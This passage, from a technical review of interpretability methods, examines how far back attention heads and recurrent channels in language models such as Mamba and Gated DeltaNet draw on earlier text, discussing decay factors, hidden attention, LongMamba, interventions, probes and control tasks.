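and c appears in it however the head distributes its weight. The norm of f(x_j) nevertheless credits c to each token again. A token can have a large norm even though moving its weight to another token would barely alter the output. Kobayashi and colleagues' f includes a constant of this kind, the bias of the value transformation.

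Contributions can also cancel. Suppose two recent tokens contribute vectors of length 0.8 in exactly opposite directions, and a distant token contributes one of length 0.5 at right angles to both. The distant token accounts for only 24% of the summed norms, but the recent tokens cancel, so the output is the distant token's vector alone. The dot product of each contribution with y_i, divided by the dot product of y_i with itself, handles this case. These shares sum to 1, and the distant token's share here is 1.

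Because tokens' contributions can cancel out, a head's attention weights can change without changing its output. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes how Brunner and colleagues (2020) split the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that does not. There are at least 1,871 independent ways to shift weight between tokens without affecting the output when a head has 2,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 numbers. Some of these move weight from recent tokens to distant ones, which changes the mean attention distance.

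Nor can any measure taken at the head's output show whether later layers use what it writes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began a continuing dispute about whether attention weights explain what a model does. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jain and Wallace ran two tests on models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

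In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they left the word out. The measures agreed poorly. In the second, they kept the rest of the trained model fixed and either shuffled the attention weights or searched for a very different set of them. The predictions mostly stayed the same, except in rare cases where a few highly informative words decided the answer. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

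Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. They accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the second test, because training could not have produced a model with the altered weights. They said a fair test would retrain the model with the new weights. They also argued that attention can be "an explanation, not the explanation", since several accounts of one decision may be equally faithful to the model. However, Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments did find alternative weights by training for them, which suggests that attention is not always a faithful explanation.

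Bastings and Filippova think the dispute asks the wrong thing of attention. If the aim is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, saliency methods already do that. A simple one takes the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in it, and multiplies it by the vector itself:

saliency of word i = (gradient of the output with respect to x_i) · x_i

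Saliency methods follow the whole computation from input to prediction, whereas an attention weight describes a single step, at which the vectors may already mix information from several words. However, some saliency methods give unreliable results, and those that blank out words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The early evidence also came from a narrow range of models, mostly text classifiers built on recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. Random attention weights hardly affect these classifiers, but a translation model gets much worse with uniform weights. The results may therefore not carry over to models that depend heavily on attention.

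In their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) regard attention as a partial but valuable signal. They hold that it is good for suggesting hypotheses, but that only an intervention can establish which patterns drive a model's behaviour. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) sets up such a test for language models. It first confirms that the intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention, then tests whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could just mean that the attention weights had hardly moved.

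### From one prediction to a head's general role

Most of this dispute is about explanations of single decisions, which Bibal and colleagues call local explanations. They distinguish these from global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour as a whole. A claim that a head specialises in distant text is global, so some of the arguments apply to it more than others.

The claim that a head looks far back is about its attention weights, so poor agreement between those weights and gradients barely weakens it.

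The shuffling test matters more because it helps show whether the network depends on how far back the head looks. If a researcher moves a head's attention weight from distant tokens to recent ones at thousands of positions and the loss stays the same, the network does not need this head to attend where it does, at least while the other heads are working normally. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument for retraining is weaker here because the claim is about an existing network, and retraining would produce a different one. Their objection does apply if the loss rises, because the later layers were never trained on input produced by such attention weights, and the unfamiliar input alone may have caused the increase.

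Having several possible explanations limits how far a finding generalises. If a retrained model reaches the same accuracy with different weights, the task does not require the original pattern, though the original model may still rely on it.

A researcher can add up saliency scores by distance over many predictions to get a profile of how far back the whole network draws on its input. This profile does not identify which head retrieved the information, and Bastings and Filippova accept that studying the role of attention inside a model is still a justified aim.

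## Reading how long a recurrent channel remembers

A recurrent channel has no attention weights to inspect, so claims about how far back it remembers are usually based on its decay factors. These are hard to interpret directly, because a channel with a factor of 0.999 remembers ten times as long as one with a factor of 0.99.

If the decay factor a is constant, a share a^k of an input remains after k tokens. Setting this share to 1/e, and then to one half, gives

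retention time = −1 / ln a

half-life = ln 2 × retention time ≈ 0.69 × retention time

| Decay factor | Retention time (tokens) | Half-life (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 1,386 |

Rounding a factor close to 1 destroys most of the information about retention time. A factor printed as 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 upwards, so the channel's retention time could be anything from about 200 tokens upwards. Averaging factors is just as risky. Two channels with factors of 0.9 and 0.999 have an average retention time of about 500 tokens, but their average factor, 0.9495, corresponds to 19 tokens. Researchers should therefore convert each factor to a retention time before averaging.

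The retention time is also not a limit on memory, since 14% of an input remains after two retention times and 5% after three.

### Decay that depends on the input

In Mamba the decay factor changes from token to token, so there is no single a to convert. Suppose a channel has a factor of 0.999 on 24 tokens in a row, then 0.01 on a full stop, and repeats this pattern. Within a sentence it keeps nearly everything, and at each full stop it loses 99% of what it held.

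The arithmetic mean of the 25 factors is 0.959, which implies a half-life of about 17 tokens. The geometric mean is 0.831, which implies about 3.7. The comparison below shows how much of an input would remain under each mean and how much the channel actually keeps.

| | After 10 tokens | After 24 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the arithmetic mean | 66% | 37% | 36% |
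| Predicted from the geometric mean | 16% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Input that arrives with a full stop | 99% | 98% | 1.0% |
| Input that arrives five tokens before a full stop | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The geometric mean is exact over whole cycles of 25 tokens because it is calculated from the product of the factors. Neither mean describes a memory that keeps its contents almost intact and then clears them at a boundary.

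Following individual inputs gives a more informative summary. The researcher picks a position in held-out text, multiplies the decay factors that follow it, and counts the tokens until the product drops below 1/e. Repeating this from many positions gives a distribution of retention times. In the example, the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 25, with a mean of 13. If the text ends before the product reaches the threshold, the count is only a lower bound.

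Counting the tokens until the product falls to one half, as well as to 1/e, can reveal whether a channel clears its memory abruptly. With constant decay, the count to one half would be about 0.69 of the count to 1/e. In the example the two counts are identical, because the full stop takes the product past both thresholds at once.

Retention times also depend on the text. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Mamba sequences of 64 tokens in which one token recurred every 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 positions, or not at all. The step size Δ_t, which sets the decay factor, was larger on average when repetition was rarer, and a larger step means faster forgetting. A retention time measured on repetitive text, such as tables or code, may therefore overestimate how long the channel remembers ordinary prose.

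### Hidden attention adds writing and reading

The coefficient that Ali and colleagues call hidden attention combines the decay product with the channel's writing and reading strengths. For an earlier token j and the output at token i, its value for one state coordinate is

C_i × (a_i × … × a_(j+1)) × Δ_j B_j

The layer computes the number B_j from token j and the number C_i from token i, and the channel's coefficient is the sum over its coordinates. All the channels in a layer use the same B and C and differ only in their step sizes and in the learned number A.

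The step size appears twice in this formula because it affects both forgetting and writing. In the example above, if A = −1 and B and C are the same for every token, an ordinary token has a step size of 0.001 and a full stop has one of 4.6. The full stop therefore clears the channel and also writes its own input 4,600 times as strongly as an ordinary token does. On the last word of a sentence, 98.5% of the hidden attention falls on the full stop before the sentence, 1% on the full stop before that, and 0.5% on all 24 tokens of the sentence itself. The coefficients show that this channel mostly stores punctuation, although the decay factors alone would suggest that it stores the current sentence.

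This link between forgetting and writing may explain an odd pattern in Airlangga and colleagues' results. Early tokens contributed more to the final state in random sequences than in repetitive ones, even though the random sequences had a larger average step size and so faster forgetting on average. Larger steps also write more strongly, which could outweigh the faster decay. The average also covers all channels, and the slow channels that carry early tokens may not follow it.

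With these coefficients, a researcher can compute the same summaries as for an attention head, such as the median distance and the share beyond a window. Some coefficients are negative, so the researcher has to add up the coordinates and then take absolute values.

The coefficients still cover only part of a Mamba layer. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, point out that the formula ignores the short convolution before the recurrence, the activation functions and the output gate. They write the whole layer as a product of matrices:

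H = (gate) × (hidden attention) × (activation) × (convolution)

The convolution spreads each coefficient over a few neighbouring tokens, which matters much more at a distance of 2 than at 500, where it has little effect. The gate multiplies every coefficient at one output position by the same number, so it changes only how much that position should count in an average over the text, as with a gated attention head. Wolf and colleagues report that the fuller matrices gave better explanations of model outputs for both images and text.

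### LongMamba's local and global channels

Ye and colleagues began LongMamba, their method for extending Mamba's reach, by plotting the hidden attention of five channels from layer 12 of Mamba-130M. They used a text of 2,000 tokens, the length of the model's training texts, and outlined every coefficient above 0.001. In three channels, the outlined region covered only nearby tokens. In the other two, it covered the whole text but did not expand to cover all of a 16,000-token text. Plots of 48 randomly chosen channels showed similar patterns.

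The cutoff of 0.001 is generous. If a coefficient starts at 1 and decays at a constant rate, it stays above 0.001 for 6.9 retention times, so a channel with a retention time of 290 tokens appears to cover all 2,000. Doubling the writing strength would extend the outlined region without changing the decay.

Ye and colleagues' automatic rule takes each channel's decay product over the training length, averages it across the channel's state coordinates, and labels the channel global if the average exceeds a threshold. One slowly decaying coordinate can therefore get the whole channel labelled global. The rule would also split a continuous range of decay rates into two classes, so the labels aren't evidence that two kinds of channel exist.

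For each model, they tried 11 thresholds from 10^−40 to 0.5 and kept the one with the best average score on LongBench-E, a set of 13 tasks on long documents. The retention times below are the shortest that each threshold allows if decay is constant. For Mamba2-1.3B, for example, the shortest retention time is 2,000 / −ln 0.05 = 668.

| Model | Training length | Threshold | Shortest "global" retention time | LongBench-E, original | LongBench-E, LongMamba |
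|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,000 | 10^−30 | 29 tokens | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 2,000 | 0.05 | 668 tokens | 8.2% | 17.3% |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 4,000 | 10^−5 | about 350 tokens | 11.4% | 17.8% |

The label "global" thus refers to very different retention times in different models. In Mamba-1.4B, a channel with a retention time of 29 tokens counts as global under the rule, although it keeps only 0.1% of an input after 200 tokens. In Mamba2-1.3B, a component with a retention time of 600 tokens counts as local.

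After classifying the channels, LongMamba filters the tokens that enter the global ones. Each channel skips tokens whose step size is below a cutoff, so the channel's state neither decays nor takes in anything new at those tokens. Ye and colleagues use five sample texts to set the cutoff for each channel and text length, so that the total decay over the long text roughly equals the total decay over a training text. For a text eight times the training length, the filter has to remove seven-eighths of the summed step sizes. It removes the smallest steps first, so the channel skips at least seven-eighths of the tokens.

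Ye and colleagues report that the filter also helped Zamba2-1.2B on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-context tasks. Average accuracy rose from 7.0% to 31.6% at 16,000 tokens and from 2.7% to 13.8% at 32,000. On one task, finding a key hidden in 32,000 tokens of essays, accuracy rose from 0% to 73%.

### What LongMamba's gains show

The LongBench-E scores are somewhat inflated because the thresholds were chosen on that benchmark, but the effect is probably small. In a sweep of 16 thresholds for Mamba2-1.3B, average accuracy ranged from 14.9% to 17.3%, far above the original 8.2%. The RULER gains do not have this problem, since Ye and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen on LongBench-E.

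The gains show that changing how these channels forget changes what the model can do with long inputs, which is good evidence that the model uses them (claim 3). To show that global channels are "primarily responsible" for long-context ability, Ye and colleagues would also need to make the same change to the local channels, or remove each group in turn. The paper and its appendix report neither experiment.

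DeciMamba, the closest earlier method, drops tokens for all channels. With Mamba-1.4B, it scored 13.4% on LongBench-E, against LongMamba's 17.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that LongMamba does better because it treats the two groups of channels differently, but the methods also differ in how they choose tokens and in which layers they act.

The threshold results give conflicting indirect evidence on the same point. In Mamba2-1.3B, lowering the threshold to 10^−5 included components with retention times as short as 174 tokens and reduced accuracy to 14.9%, which is expected if only the slowest components need the filter. In Mamba-1.4B, however, the best threshold included channels with retention times of 29 tokens.

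It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better memory for distant text. On a collection of books, the original models' perplexity (e raised to the average loss) rose above 40 once the text exceeded 10,000 tokens, while LongMamba kept it below 20. A model that had only forgotten distant text should predict about as well as it does with a short context. The steep rise suggests that long inputs disrupted the original models more generally, including their use of recent text. The filter may help mainly by preventing this disruption.

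The results for individual tasks partly fit that explanation. With Mamba-1.4B, accuracy rose from 16% to 46% on a code-completion task, but only from 4.6% to 4.8% on finding the right passage in a long document. The hidden-key result on RULER is better evidence for distant memory. However, Zamba2 is a hybrid, so its attention layers may have done some of the retrieval once the filter had stabilised the rest of the model.

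### Clearing slow channels

Airlangga and colleagues intervened on channels chosen by cumulative decay. Their task was a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by a prompt such as "Mike likes". They labelled a channel long-term if more than 70% of its state coordinates kept at least 0.7 of their contents from the start of the list to the end. For eight statements, or about 32 tokens, a coordinate needs a retention time of only about 90 tokens to meet the 0.7 threshold. They computed the labels from a single input.

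They then set the decay factors of these channels to zero at the first statement, in the three layers of Falcon Mamba 7B with the most long-term channels. The model became much worse at recalling the first statement, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The intervention also impaired recall in Mamba-1.4B, but less so on lists of 32 statements, where the model already had trouble recalling the first one.

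This is direct evidence that slow channels carry information about the first statement, but weaker evidence for a division of labour between slow and fast channels. Setting a decay factor to zero erases what the channel held before that token. A fast channel would have lost this information by the end of the list anyway, so clearing the channel at the start should do little harm, even if the model relies on it heavily for recent statements. Statements that arrive after the clearing can still enter the slow channels, so the experiment also does not test whether slow channels help with recent recall.

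### What decay rates leave out

A retention time is how long an input would last in a channel if the channel stored it and nothing else interfered. Hidden attention also accounts for how strongly the channel writes and reads. But some recurrent designs erase stored content when they write, and decay factors do not describe this erasure.

Gated DeltaNet is one such design. Each head stores key-value pairs in a matrix, and before it writes a new value it removes what the matrix currently holds for that key. If the keys have length 1 and erasure is at full strength, a second write with the same key removes the old value completely, even with a decay factor of 1. A write with a similar key removes part of the old value. If the cosine similarity between the keys is 0.3, the old value loses 0.3², or 9%, of its strength, about as much as it would lose over nine tokens of decay at 0.99.

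Slow decay can lead to more erasure. *Muir* (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026) studies Gated DeltaNet-2, in which each row of the matrix has its own decay. Slow rows accumulate hundreds or thousands of writes, so their contents become much larger than those of fast rows, by more than a factor of ten at the extremes. Simple arithmetic predicts a gap of this size. If writes are independent and equally large, and nothing is erased, a row's typical size is proportional to 1/√(1 − a²), where a is the decay factor. This is 2.3 for a = 0.9 and 22 for a = 0.999. The large rows dominate the output, and *Muir* argues that the model compensates by erasing more strongly when it writes, which destroys stored associations early.

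Their own model rescales the rows when it reads them. A version with fixed scaling found a hidden key with nearly 100% accuracy in texts of up to a million tokens, while Gated DeltaNet-2 failed beyond 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The two models also differ in other ways, so the readout may not explain the whole gap.

In experiments, removing a slow component may do more damage than removing a fast one simply because the slow component's output is larger.

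Some designs normalise each head's output, which adds a further complication. *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which describes the recurrent design RetNet, includes this step because heads with different decay factors produce outputs of different sizes. Normalisation cancels any constant that multiplies a head's whole output. If a head has written nothing new since an early token, decay can shrink its state to 1% of its former size and normalisation will still restore the output to its earlier size. The memory of such a head therefore depends on how much of an old input remains relative to everything stored since.

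After normalisation, RetNet multiplies the heads' outputs by a gate that depends on the current token, and Mamba has a similar gate. A slow head may therefore contribute almost nothing at all but a few tokens. Later layers may still not use what passes the gate.

### Timescales fixed by design or left over from initialisation

A spread of fast and slow channels is often taken as a sign that the network has learned to divide its memory by range. In some networks, though, the designers chose the spread, as they did in LSTMs with a preset timescale for each unit. RetNet's default decay factors are

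1 − 2^(−5−h), for heads h = 0, 1, 2, …

and its language-modelling experiments used factors between 1 − 1/32 and 1 − 1/512. These correspond to retention times of about 31 and 511 tokens. They are the same in every layer, do not depend on the input, and stay fixed during training. A table of RetNet's decay factors would look the same for a trained network and an untrained one.

In other designs, training can change the decay but may not change it much. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, examined the two numbers that, together with the input, set each head's decay in Gated DeltaNet. After training on 5 billion tokens, the correlation between initial and final values across heads was 0.93 for one number and 0.94 for the other, so heads that started with slow decay tended to keep it.

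The default starting values produce a mixture of fast and slow heads before training. The decay rate has two factors, one a random number between 0 and 16 and the other between 0.001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If the input's own contribution is zero, the retention time is 1 divided by the product of these factors. About 40% of untrained heads then have retention times below 10 tokens, and about 13% have retention times above 100. In a model with 108 heads, like the one Feng and colleagues trained, about 14 heads would be classed as slow before training.

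The retention times a network starts with can still matter after training. Feng and colleagues' method, DAMI, replaces the random starting values with retention times spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 1 to 4,096 tokens. It also makes the decay respond more strongly to the input in some layers than in others. This raised Gated DeltaNet's average accuracy at finding planted facts from 30.4% to 44.4%, and raised that of four other recurrent designs by 5 to 17 percentage points. Ordinary language modelling performance changed little. The comparison used one trained model for each design and starting scheme, and it does not identify which heads retrieve the facts.

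Shortening the longest timescale to 1,024 tokens cut Gated DeltaNet's average accuracy to 23.1%, which suggests that slow heads help with this task. But on the variant with several competing keys, accuracy rose slightly, from 19.9% to 21.4%. Feng and colleagues' retention times leave out erasure and interference from later inputs, so they can't show whether those inputs limited accuracy on that variant.

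A network may not need a spread of timescales. *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports on Mamba models with one shared decay, or no explicit decay, instead of the usual separate ones. At the same level of pre-training, these models performed slightly better than standard Mamba on unfamiliar kinds of text. The separate decays only made pre-training converge faster. These were newly trained models, so the result does not show that an existing model could do without its slow channels.

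A researcher can find out what training contributed by running the same held-out text through the trained network and its untrained starting point, then comparing the retention times channel by channel. If the initial weights are lost, the researcher can estimate the spread of initial retention times from several new initialisations under the same rules, but can't tell from them which channels started with long retention times.

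The comparison should include the retention times themselves as well as their correlation. If training made every channel's retention time ten times longer, the correlation between the logarithms of the initial and final times would still be 1. The decay also depends on the input through weights that training adjusts, so retention times on real text could change even if the two numbers that Feng and colleagues tracked stayed nearly constant.

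If the trained network's retention times match those of the untrained network, its decay rates are no evidence that it learned to specialise. It may still have learned to write distant information into the channels that happened to start with slow decay. That would change the writing and reading strengths, which the researcher can check by comparing hidden attention in the two networks.

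## Testing what a component carries: changed inputs and probes

Attention weights and decay factors show how far back a component can reach, but not what information its activity contains. To test whether a component carries information from more than 500 tokens back (claim 2), an experimenter can change the distant text and check whether the component's activity changes. The experimenter can also train a classifier to predict some feature of the distant text from that activity.

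### Two openings with the same continuation

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, borrowed a method from brain research, in which two groups of people follow the same passage of a story after different openings. They applied it to an LSTM that predicts the next word and has two layers of 650 units:

1. They chose 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and".
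2. They ran the network on each original sentence, then on versions that put 30 other passages from the novel in place of the first part.
3. After the join, the network received the same words in every run. At each word they recorded how much each unit's activity differed between the original and the altered versions.
4. They fitted a smooth curve to these differences and took the unit's timescale to be the number of words until the difference had roughly halved.

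In the simplest recurrent channel, this procedure recovers the half-life. If the decay factors and inputs after the join are the same in both runs, only the stored state differs, and after k words the difference is

h_k − h'_k = (a_k × … × a_1) × (h_0 − h'_0)

In an LSTM, the test also captures two effects that a product of forget gates leaves out, namely how the opening text affects later gates and how it affects the input from the lower layer.

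Chien and colleagues obtained usable curves for 635 units in the upper layer. About 70% had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% were over 7 words. In a second LSTM, which reads one character at a time, over 63% of units had timescales under 3 characters. They also found fewer long-timescale units in a partly trained recurrent network than in a fully trained one of the same design, which suggests that training creates many of these units.

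Lakretz and colleagues had already identified some units in the word-level network. One unit carries the information that a subject is singular and another that it is plural, so that the verb can agree with it. The activity of a third, the "syntax unit", follows the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure. The two number units had timescales of about 3 words, and the syntax unit had a timescale of about 7.

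A timescale of three words seems short for units that help with agreement over long distances, but it may reflect where Chien and colleagues joined the texts. The text after ", and" often begins a new clause with its own subject, which would give a unit that tracks grammatical number something new to store. The same unit might hold a subject's number much longer when no new subject appears.

The timescales were fairly stable when Chien and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences (a correlation of 0.82 with the original timescales) or placed the join after the 15th word of a sentence (0.83). But most timescales fell to nearly zero when the opening and the continuation were separate sentences. A unit's timescale therefore depends on the kind of text used to measure it, and a claim about 500 tokens of ordinary prose needs a test on text with many full stops.

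They also shuffled the words of the opening instead of replacing them. They concluded that the units' memory depends largely on which words had occurred, not on their order, because most units had similar timescales either way. Half-times are weak support for this because they don't measure how large the difference was at the join, so a unit could have the same half-time whether word order mattered a little or a lot.

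### Integration windows

Changing a single word gives a finer measurement. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped one word at a time in passages of 600 words and recorded how the activity of each unit in GPT-2 small changed at later positions. They drew the new word from the five that another model considered most probable in that place, so the text stayed plausible. A unit's integration window is the average change at each distance Δ from the swapped word:

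θ(Δ) = average of | activity at position k + Δ with the original word k − activity with the new word k |

They divided by θ(0) so that every window starts at 1. The formula that fitted best combines two kinds of decline:

θ(Δ) / θ(0) ≈ c (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) e^(−bΔ)

The first term is a power law, which has no retention time because its decline slows as the distance grows. The second term decays at a constant rate, with a retention time of 1/b. The median c rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11, so the power law contributed more in later layers. Both terms also declined more slowly in later layers.

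A half-time is a poor summary of such a window, because a unit with a short half-time can still get most of its summed influence from distant words. Skrill and Norman-Haignere report medians close to c = 0.27, a = 0.51 and b = 0.70 for various later layers. With these values, the influence of a word halves within two positions, but 2.6% of it remains at a distance of 100 and 1.1% at 500. At the end of a 600-word passage, words at least 100 positions back would supply 54% of the summed influence.

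Changing a distant word almost always changes a component's later activity slightly, so claim 2 also needs a minimum effect size. One option is to divide the change by the typical difference in the component's activity between two unrelated texts. If that difference is 1.0 and swapping a word 500 tokens back changes the activity by 0.002, the component carries very little information about the swapped word. To test one head, a researcher should measure the change in that head's output, since a change in the residual stream may have come from any earlier component.

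The windows also depended on sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere strung together 12-word sentences without punctuation, and in later layers of GPT-2 a word's influence dropped once its sentence had ended. They did not study how units within a layer differ in this way.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, used a model's predictions to measure how much it relies on recent words. They kept the last 1 to 20 words of a 100-word text, deleted, shuffled or randomised everything before them, and compared the predicted probabilities with those for the full text. The loss of information declined roughly as a power law as they kept more words, with a sharp drop once the kept words covered the whole current sentence. This drop nearly disappeared when they removed the last punctuation mark.

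GPT-2's later layers responded to sentence boundaries without punctuation, but its predictions hardly did. The two studies used different texts and measures, which may explain the difference. It could also arise if some of the information in the later layers has little effect on predictions. Liu and Ding preferred to measure predictions partly because internal nodes "may or may not directly contribute to model behavior".

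A window also doesn't show what information the component carries about the distant word. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how important each position in a short context was to each layer. The profiles were almost identical across texts, with correlations above 0.99, and the pattern persisted when the words were scrambled. A layer's sensitivity to a position can therefore be largely fixed, regardless of what the word there means.

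### Reading the token k positions back

Probes can test for a specific piece of information. To find out how far back a head's memory goes, an experimenter records the head's output h at many positions and trains a probe to name the token k positions earlier. A linear probe computes

probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where W and b are numbers learned from training examples. The experimenter tests the probe on new documents, repeats the procedure for other values of k, and plots accuracy against k. A fast head's curve should fall within a few tokens, and a slow head's should fall later.

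Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained such probes on every layer of two Llama models to identify tokens from three positions back to one ahead. On ordinary text, accuracy gradually fell in later layers for the current and previous tokens, and rose for the next one. At the last token of a name or a long word, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars", for example, while it builds a representation of *Star Wars*.

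A probe for single tokens can therefore fail on a component that still carries their combined meaning. At a distance of 500 tokens, it makes more sense to probe for information that would still help the model predict the next token, such as a character's name or the document's subject.

The curves need a baseline because some tokens are easy to guess. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict tokens ahead of the current position and compared them with a baseline that guessed from token frequencies alone. Eight tokens ahead, it could not distinguish the probes from this baseline in any layer of three models. A probe for earlier tokens needs a stronger baseline, since recent words also give clues about distant ones. The experimenter can train a second classifier on just the last few tokens. If this classifier correctly identifies the token 20 positions back 12% of the time, a 12%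 score from a head's probe is no evidence that the head carries information from before those last few tokens.

*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) repeated its attention analysis on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that correlations in language could not produce the result. Some patterns remained, but the evidence for others became inconclusive. The paper suggests that random tokens disturbed a pattern of decay with distance that the models had learned. A component may likewise remember random tokens differently from prose, so random text works best as an additional test.

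### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also do well because it has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task was to name each word's part of speech from ELMo's activity at that word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same throughout the text. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only succeed by memorising which tag went with which word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

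| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller hidden layers made probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, but that dropout, a common way to discourage memorisation, did not reliably help.

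For a claim about distance, the random labels should depend on the current token. If they depended on the token 500 positions back, a head that carried that token's identity perfectly would also do well on the control, so its selectivity would be low.

In a hypothetical example with two heads, the probe predicts which of 20 characters in a novel was mentioned 500 tokens earlier, so chance accuracy is 5%. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 20 names, and the probe predicts the name assigned to the current word.

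| | Distant character | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 62% | 55% | 7 |
| Head B | 48% | 10% | 38 |

Head A's probe can learn most of an arbitrary list because the head's activity clearly identifies the current word. The probe might reach much of its 62% the same way, by learning which characters tend to appear near words such as "regiment" or "ballroom". Head B's probe can memorise very little about the current word, so its 48% is better evidence that the head carries the distant name.

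Head A may still carry the name, because a control score of 55% does not mean that memorisation produced 55 of the 62 points. The classifier trained on recent text helps show whether it does. If that classifier scores 20%, head A's 62% must come largely from something other than recent text. If it scores 60%, head A adds almost nothing to what the recent text already provides.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a further problem with selectivity. Accuracy on the control task depends on the network's activity as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. A linear probe scored 48.8% on the random tags when it read from a trained GPT-2, but 35.8% when it read from a GPT-2 with random weights. A larger probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

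This affects comparisons between fast and slow heads because a fast head usually holds the current word in a form that is easy to read. That raises its control accuracy and lowers its selectivity, even if it carries as much distant information as a slow head. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo. Its first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Researchers should therefore report task accuracy and control accuracy along with selectivity.

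The same issue looks different when measured in nats. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's average loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target T without looking at the network, I(T; R) is the information the activity R holds about T, and KL is the extra loss from an imperfect probe. For 20 equally common names, H(T) is 3.0 nats. If the probe's loss on new text is 2.1 nats, then I(T; R) is at least 0.9 nats, because KL is never negative. The head must hold some information about the name, but part or all of it may come from the recent words. If a classifier trained on those words alone has a loss of 2.2 nats, the probe's loss is only 0.1 nats lower.

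Pimentel and colleagues proposed randomising the activity instead of the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two controls are nearly equivalent, and recommend using one of them to choose a probe. In their tests of over 10,000 probe settings, though, the rank correlation between the two controls was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They consider this good agreement because measuring the same control by accuracy and by loss gave similarly low correlations. With correlations this weak, the choice of control can easily change which probe looks best.

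### Description-length probing

A probe's accuracy at the end of training also doesn't show how hard the information was to extract. With enough examples, a probe may predict a name equally well from a head that represents it plainly and from one that mixes it with other information. Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, accounts for the amount of training data.

In one version, the experimenter divides the examples into blocks and assigns the first block the loss that pure guessing would give. A probe trained on the first block predicts the second, a probe trained on the first two predicts the third, and so on. The description length is the total loss over all the blocks, so a head scores well only if a probe can learn from few examples. The following invented case has 10,000 examples and the same 20 names, and guessing gives a loss of 3.0 nats per example.

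| Examples in block | Loss per example, head C | Loss per example, head D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 6,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total loss (nats)** | **12,600** | **16,800** |

Both probes end with a loss of 1.0, but head C has the shorter description because its probe needed fewer examples. Random labels give long descriptions because the probe has to see a word before it can learn its label. But information from recent words can have a short description, so this method needs the recent-text baseline as much as an ordinary probe does.

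### Relay through layers

Changed inputs and probes can both detect information from distant tokens in a head that attends only to the last three tokens, because an earlier layer may have moved that information to one of those three positions.

Heads that look back three tokens can relay information at most 36 tokens over 12 layers, and would need 167 layers to relay it 500 tokens. If such a head in a 12-layer model carries a name from 500 tokens back, some earlier component must have looked back much further than three tokens.

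Relay may partly explain why Skrill and Norman-Haignere found longer windows in later layers, and why the upper layer of Chien and colleagues' LSTM retained the opening for longer than the lower one. Direct reading could produce the same patterns. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* studied models in which some layers attend only to a recent window and others to the whole text. Smaller windows in the local layers made the global layers favour recent tokens more strongly, so how far back a head attends can depend on what other layers have done to its input.

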